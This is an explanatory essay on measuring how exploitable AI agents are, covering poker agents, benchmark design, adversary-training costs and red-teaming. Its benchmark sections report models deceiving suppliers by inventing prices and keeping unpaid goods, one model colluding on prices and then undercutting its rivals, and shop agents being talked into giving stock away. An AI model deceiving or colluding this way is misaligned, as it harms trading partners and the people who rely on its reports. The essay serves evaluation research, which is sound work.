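Ordinary average performance measures an agent only against opponents who have not studied it, and exploitability only against those who have studied it without limit.

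Small changes in these weights can reverse a decision. Always playing paper wins 0.3 a game from the 50/30/20 agent, but a worst-case opponent would answer with scissors and win every game. If such an opponent turns up with probability q, always playing paper earns

0.3(1 − q) − q

This beats the uniform strategy, which earns 0, only while q is below about 23 percent. Estimating q is hard. Past contests are an unreliable guide, since few people study an agent until they can win something by beating it.

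### Trying to exploit and stay safe

AlphaExploitem, the agent in the paper of the same name, aims for the extra winnings without the extra risk. It plays Kuhn and Leduc poker and keeps a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. One neural network summarizes each past hand, and a second combines the summaries into a description of how the opponent plays. The agent trained against three groups: strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of past versions, and simple players with built-in flaws, such as one that raises almost every time.

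The table compares the agent's average winnings per hand with those of an equilibrium strategy. The last column averages what a best response would win from each opponent.

| Opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, flawed players from training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Leduc, flawed players from training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new flawed players | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

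In Leduc poker, the agent won more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy, even against players it had not faced in training. Without the record of earlier hands, its winnings against the players from training fell from 1.10 to 0.54, so about half of those winnings came from adjusting to the opponent.

The evidence that AlphaExploitem is hard to exploit is much weaker. The paper checks that it roughly holds its own against an equilibrium player, but an equilibrium player never looks for weaknesses. Nobody has yet reported how much a best response would win from AlphaExploitem. Nearly all the test opponents also followed fixed rules. An opponent that changed its play could raise wildly for fifty hands, wait for AlphaExploitem to start calling with weak cards, and then bet only with strong ones. Training an adversary over whole sessions against a frozen copy of AlphaExploitem would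 show how much AlphaExploitem could lose this way.

Brown and Sandholm avoided the problem by having Libratus make little attempt to exploit its opponents, because trying to exploit others generally opens a player to exploitation in return. They mention one exception, a conservative family of methods that risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. If an opponent's errors have lost at least five chips on average, an agent can take risks worth up to five chips and still do no worse than the game value overall. The agent keeps its guarantee, but it cannot exploit an opponent who has not yet made a mistake that an equilibrium strategy would profit from.

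### More players and shared interests

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer limits what the agent can lose. In one such game, three players each choose heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a chip. If all three match, nobody pays.

One equilibrium is for everyone to flip a fair coin. A player who switches to always choosing heads while the others keep flipping still averages zero, so nobody can gain by changing alone. Another equilibrium is for everyone to choose heads, since anyone who switched to tails would lose two chips. If one player flips a coin while the other two choose heads, the coin-flipper is the odd one out half the time and loses one chip per game on average. All three are following equilibrium strategies, but the coin-flipper's comes from a different equilibrium than the other two players'.

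NashConv is zero when all three players flip coins, so it doesn't reflect this loss. The other two can cause it without planning to, since both might prefer heads. The coin-flipper has no safer option, because any other mix of heads and tails would lose more than a chip per game if the others both chose the side it picked less often.

Researchers knew about this problem when they chose which form of poker to work on. Brown and Sandholm note that the two-player game rules out collusion and stops a bad player from making a mediocre one look good. They later built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em. In 2019 it won about 48 mBB per hand over 10,000 hands against tables of five professionals, with a standard error of 25. *AlphaExploitem* lists Pluribus with DeepStack and Libratus among programs that learned near-equilibrium strategies with low exploitability. But in a six-player game, low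 exploitability by a single opponent would not have protected Pluribus from two opponents who coordinated their bets. Its result measures how well it did against professionals playing for themselves. Testing how well it resists collusion would require training a pair of adversaries together.

The guarantee also fails with two players if they share some interests. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't hurt the agent without giving up its own winnings. When both players can gain from a deal, a stubborn or confused partner can make both lose, however well the agent plays.

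In an example from outside games, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. A shopkeeper that refused every sale would avoid such losses but would be useless. A tester therefore needs to measure the agent's profits with both hostile and ordinary customers, because testing it only with hostile customers would reward refusing sales, and testing it only with ordinary ones would not reveal that it can be talked into giving goods away.

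### Are frozen agents a fair test?

One view is that adversarial tests hold AI agents to a standard no human has ever met, because nobody can reset a Go professional to the same state of mind and attack them thousands of times until something works. A human attacked this way might also have blind spots.

This is a sound objection to comparing people with machines. KataGo's losses show that it has a weakness most human players don't share, but they don't show that humans are less exploitable overall, because nobody has a way to measure human exploitability.

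It is less convincing as an objection to the test itself, because many deployed agents are frozen between updates. A developer may run thousands of copies of one language model with the same weights. Unless the developer adds memory, each copy starts a new conversation without information from earlier ones. An attacker can experiment on some copies and use what works on the rest.

This changes whether an attack is worth finding. Suppose an attack costs C to develop, earns g each time, and works n times before the victim adjusts. It pays if

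ng > C

An exploit that costs $10,000 to develop and earns $5 per use has to work more than 2,000 times to make a profit. A person would notice long before then, but a widely used model might not if each loss is small and happens in a separate conversation.

Developers can reduce n by watching for unusual losses, blocking the accounts responsible and updating the model. Libratus did something similar by filling gaps overnight, and the professionals never got much use out of the weaknesses they found. A test on a frozen copy will therefore overstate the danger to an agent whose developer can respond within a day. The test is more realistic for a model with downloadable weights, because old copies remain in use even after the developer releases a corrected version, and attackers can keep practising against them in private.

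## Why standard agent evaluations rarely measure exploitability

The evaluations published with a new AI model seldom show how much it could lose to a determined opponent. Most give the agent a task with no opponent. A few include simulated trading partners or rival models, but none of the prominent ones described here trains an opponent to beat the agent under test.

### What current evaluations report

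R&D World (2026) collected the headline results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 scored 95.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes bugs in real software. The other tests include command-line work (Terminal-Bench), operating a computer (OSWorld) and finding information on the web (BrowseComp). In all of these, the agent either completes the task or doesn't, and no opponent is trying to stop it.

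Customer-service tests add a second party. In τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024, a language model plays the customer by following a written scenario. A scenario can make the customer stubborn or misleading, but its author writes it before knowing which agent will be tested.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* comes closer to a contest. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, buying stock from suppliers by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics. The score is the average final balance over several runs, and GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes this test. The hostile suppliers are part of the simulation, and Andon Labs does not describe training them against any particular agent.

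In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models also deceived suppliers, for example by inventing past prices or keeping goods they had not paid for. A high balance therefore partly measures how well an agent exploits others.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the tested models run competing machines at one location. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when it ran alone and $10,530 over four Arena games against the other two models. Rivals like these can exploit an agent, but only with the tricks they happen to try. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

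Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, has models run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on average profit even though it made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business, so an agent that spent nothing would have ranked higher.

| Evaluation | Opponents | Main result |
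|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld, BrowseComp | None | Task score |
| τ-bench | Customers who follow written scenarios | Share of tasks completed |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated suppliers, some of them hostile | Average final balance |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Other tested models | Average final balance |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | None built in, but real customers | Average profit |
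| Game Arena | A pool of 39 models | Rating |

### The cost of training an adversary

Plomecka and colleagues published Game Arena's spending, which can be used to estimate what the missing exploitability test would cost. The 147,015 episodes cost $1.438 million in model calls. Poker made up a fifth of the episodes but 72.5 percent of the cost, because each player makes about 258 model calls in a 100-hand episode.

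If every pair of models plays its full quota of 200 poker episodes, an episode costs $35.51 on average, so one closely matched pair costs about $7,100. At that rate, training an adversary for 10,000 episodes would cost about $355,000, and training a separate one for each of the 28 models in the poker ranking would cost about $9.9 million. By comparison, adding 16 new models to Game Arena cost about $40,000 per model across all the games they played. Plomecka and colleagues could not afford even a full round-robin of ordinary matches, which would have cost another $2.37 million.

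The $355,000 estimate is probably too high, because it includes calls to both players' models. Piche and colleagues trained a small adversary on a single GPU. A tester who did the same would pay a provider only for the victim's calls, which would cost about $178,000 for an average victim. The tester would also pay to run the GPU.

Using a cheaper victim would save much more. In poker, a call to Claude Fable 5.1 costs 26.2 cents and a call to Gemini 3.7 Flash costs 1.39 cents, yet their ratings are almost identical, at 379 and 377. At the average number of calls per episode, 10,000 episodes would cost about $675,000 for Fable 5.1's side and $36,000 for Gemini's. The tester could also train an adversary against the cheaper model and try it on the more expensive one. Attacks on KataGo sometimes worked against other Go programs, though usually much less often.

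Shorter games cost less as well. The table shows average costs for both players together.

| Game | Calls per player | Cost per episode | Cost of 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, 100 hands | 258 | $35.51 | $355,000 |
| Chess | 42 | $8.06 | $81,000 |
| Four in a Row | 12 | $3.55 | $35,000 |
| Dark Hex | 9 | $0.82 | $8,200 |
| Bargaining | 4 | $0.58 | $5,800 |

A poker tester could start a new conversation for every hand instead of every hundred hands. At 36 cents a hand, 10,000 hands would cost about $3,600. But the tester would not learn whether an opponent can exploit how the agent reacts to earlier hands.

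Reducing the effect of luck mainly makes the final test cheaper. Replaying the same cards with the seats swapped narrows the uncertainty in Game Arena's poker results by about 10 percent, so the test needs about a fifth fewer episodes. With AIVAT, the method Provost and colleagues used in poker, it needs about a tenth as many hands. That could cut the cost of a 200-episode final test from $7,100 to about $710, but the adversary would still need enough training games to discover a weakness.

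In a small game, the tester can avoid most calls to the model by recording its strategy in a table. Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, did this for two language models in a three-player poker tournament where the only choices are to fold or bet everything. They used the tables as fixed opponents for their own strategies. An adversary could play millions of hands against such a table without calling the model again, but the table would be a fair substitute only if the agent played without memory of earlier hands.

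Long business simulations are much more expensive. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) in one run of Vending-Bench 2. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives a price of $40 per million tokens. At that price, the output of one run would cost $2,400 to $4,000, and 10,000 runs would cost at least $24 million. A tester could instead train a hostile supplier on single negotiations. A run contains 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a ten-message negotiation might cost about $7, and 10,000 of them about $70,000.

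All these estimates assume that 10,000 episodes are enough, but nobody knows how many a strong language model would require. Running 100,000 poker episodes would cost about $3.6 million, well over twice Game Arena's total spending. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the lack of such tests on expensive models in long games, but a poor one for their absence in Dark Hex.

### Access to hosted models

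A tester who attacks a hosted model depends on the provider to keep the model unchanged. For example, Anthropic published its report on Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and by June 11 it had changed how its safeguards handle requests about developing frontier language models.

Safeguards can also change which model answers. Data Science Dojo says that Fable 5 passes requests in some high-risk fields, including cybersecurity and biology, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but Digital Applied (2026) reports that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8.

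Two models with a fixed rule for switching between them are still one fixed strategy, so an adversary can train against it. This training becomes difficult when the provider changes the rule partway through. Board games and poker probably trigger the switch rarely, but a negotiation over medicines or security software might trigger it often.

Providers often hide the model's probabilities, but an adversary that learns by playing does not need them. Providers' terms also commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to train competing models. It is unclear whether this would cover an adversary that learns only to win a game.

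Despite these obstacles, Piche and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5 nano, and Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers against GPT-5.5. Developers also work with outside testers, such as the research organization METR, whose testing Anthropic cites in its September 2026 report on Fable 5.1. A developer could offer a similar arrangement for adversary training and promise to keep one version of its model available until the work is finished.

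### Tasks with no opponent or game value

For most agent tasks, the tester would first have to decide what exploitability means. Lanctot and colleagues, in a paper on active evaluation, define the usual problem as a set of agents and a set of tasks, with each score depending on the agent, the task and chance. This definition does not include an opponent who studies the agent before choosing a reply.

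A tester could treat the task as the opponent and search for the version in which the agent does worst. Without limits on how the task can change, the tester could choose a version that every agent fails, which would not distinguish strong agents from weak ones. For example, if no supplier in Vending-Bench 2 ever delivered anything, the $500 starting balance would cover the $2 daily fee for 250 days, and then every agent would go bankrupt.

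The tester therefore has to set rules for the hostile supplier. It might be allowed to lie about what other customers pay, but not to take the agent's money and send nothing. The supplier's goal also matters, because a supplier rewarded for its own profit has a reason to keep trading, while one rewarded for the agent's losses may refuse to sell.

Even then, nobody knows the game value, which here would be the most that any agent could guarantee itself against such a supplier. In a two-player zero-sum game, researchers can avoid this problem by testing both seats and adding the results. That doesn't work for a shopkeeper and a supplier, whose gains and losses need not cancel. A simpler measure is

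drop under attack = average balance with ordinary suppliers − average balance with the trained supplier

Suppose agent A earns $12,000 with ordinary suppliers and $5,000 with the trained one, while agent B earns $8,000 and $6,000. A's earnings drop by $7,000 and B's by $2,000. If an agent faces either ordinary suppliers or the trained one each year, A earns more on average as long as the trained supplier appears in fewer than 80 percent of years. The tester should therefore publish both balances as well as the drop.

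### Scores that go out of date

When Game Arena grew from 23 models to 39, Plomecka and colleagues could still use about 44 percent of their old episodes. The 15 models with unchanged entries kept 28,573 episodes, which had cost about $367,000, and played only 2,081 new ones against each other. Results from an adversary trained against one model are much less reusable because they are weak evidence of how exploitable the next model is. The adversary itself may still be a useful starting point for a new attack, as earlier adversaries were against KataGo.

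New models also arrive quickly. Game Arena added models in eight batches between May and November 2026, and in early October it stopped scheduling matches for six older ones. An adversary that took three months to train might be ready only after most users had moved to a newer model.

If a ranking measured exploitability, its organizers would have to run each better attack that someone found on every agent to keep the comparison fair. Developers could no longer copy scores from one another's reports into comparison tables, which Digital Applied notes Anthropic did.

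But ordinary scores go out of date too. When Game Arena updated the software that connects eight of the models to the games, Claude Opus 4.6's rating rose by 101 points. Agents can also become familiar with a fixed test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 identified its test as Vending-Bench 2 and reproduced details from a paper about it. This did not help it much. It treated complaints and supplier failures as possible traps, placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, and came twelfth. A newly trained adversary would at least be harder to recognize from published papers.

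Changing scores are mostly a practical problem. Testers can publish the adversary and its budget, rerun it on each new agent, and date the results. Even then, each figure would be only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

### Incentives to publish

High scores bring favourable coverage. Franzen's report on Fable 5.2, published within an hour of the announcement, led with its record results on outside benchmarks and its lower price. There is less direct evidence about why developers omit adversarial results, so the following explanation is an inference.

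Unlike a task score, an agent's result against a trained adversary gets worse as the tester gets better at attacking it. A developer that paid for a thorough attack could therefore publish a worse number than a competitor that barely attacked its own agent. A good result would also be hard to advertise, because readers would have to ask whether the agent was strong or the attack was weak.

Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. In its September report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent incidents. This suggests that developers might also report adversarial losses if their own safety policies, large customers or regulators required it. Independent testers have less reason to protect a particular model, but they also use rankings to attract readers. Lanctot and colleagues describe the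 ultimate goal of evaluation as finding the best agent or a full ranking, and an average over many opponents or tasks serves that goal well.

### Security testing as a partial exception

Security testers already use opponents that adapt. In red-teaming, people or automated programs try to make a model break its rules, learn from failed attempts and try again. Some testers report how often attackers succeed within a given number of attempts, which is close to measuring exploitability at a stated attacker budget. These reports show that developers can organize such tests and publish the results.

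Red-teaming mostly tests safeguards. The attacker wins if the model reveals private data or takes a forbidden action, and the result is usually the attacker's success rate. An agent could resist all of these attacks and still overpay a supplier who lied about a competing offer, because accepting a bad price breaks no rule. The cybersecurity evaluations in Anthropic's September report, by contrast, measure how well the model itself can attack software.

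People who adapt to an AI agent's behavior can quickly find weaknesses in how it does business. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the AI agent running their newsroom shop to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Security testers could run a similar exercise by paying attackers based on how much money they take from the agent without breaking the rules.

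### Where a test would already be possible

More money and a stable copy of the model would remove most of the cost and access obstacles. Evaluators would still have to decide what a hostile supplier is allowed to do, and they would still have only a lower bound on exploitability, not an exact figure. But exploitability is already clearly defined for seven of Game Arena's ten games, which are two-player and zero-sum.

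Four in a Row would not even require training an adversary. Researchers solved the game in 1988 and proved that the first player can always force a win. A tester could let the language model move first against a perfect program. If the model wins a share w of its games and loses a share l, then its exploitability in that seat is at least

1 − (w − l)

A model that won 70 percent and lost 20 percent would score at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. At Game Arena's average prices, 400 such games would cost about $700, since only the model's moves cost money. A trained adversary might win more often than the perfect program, which would not target the traps this model tends to miss.
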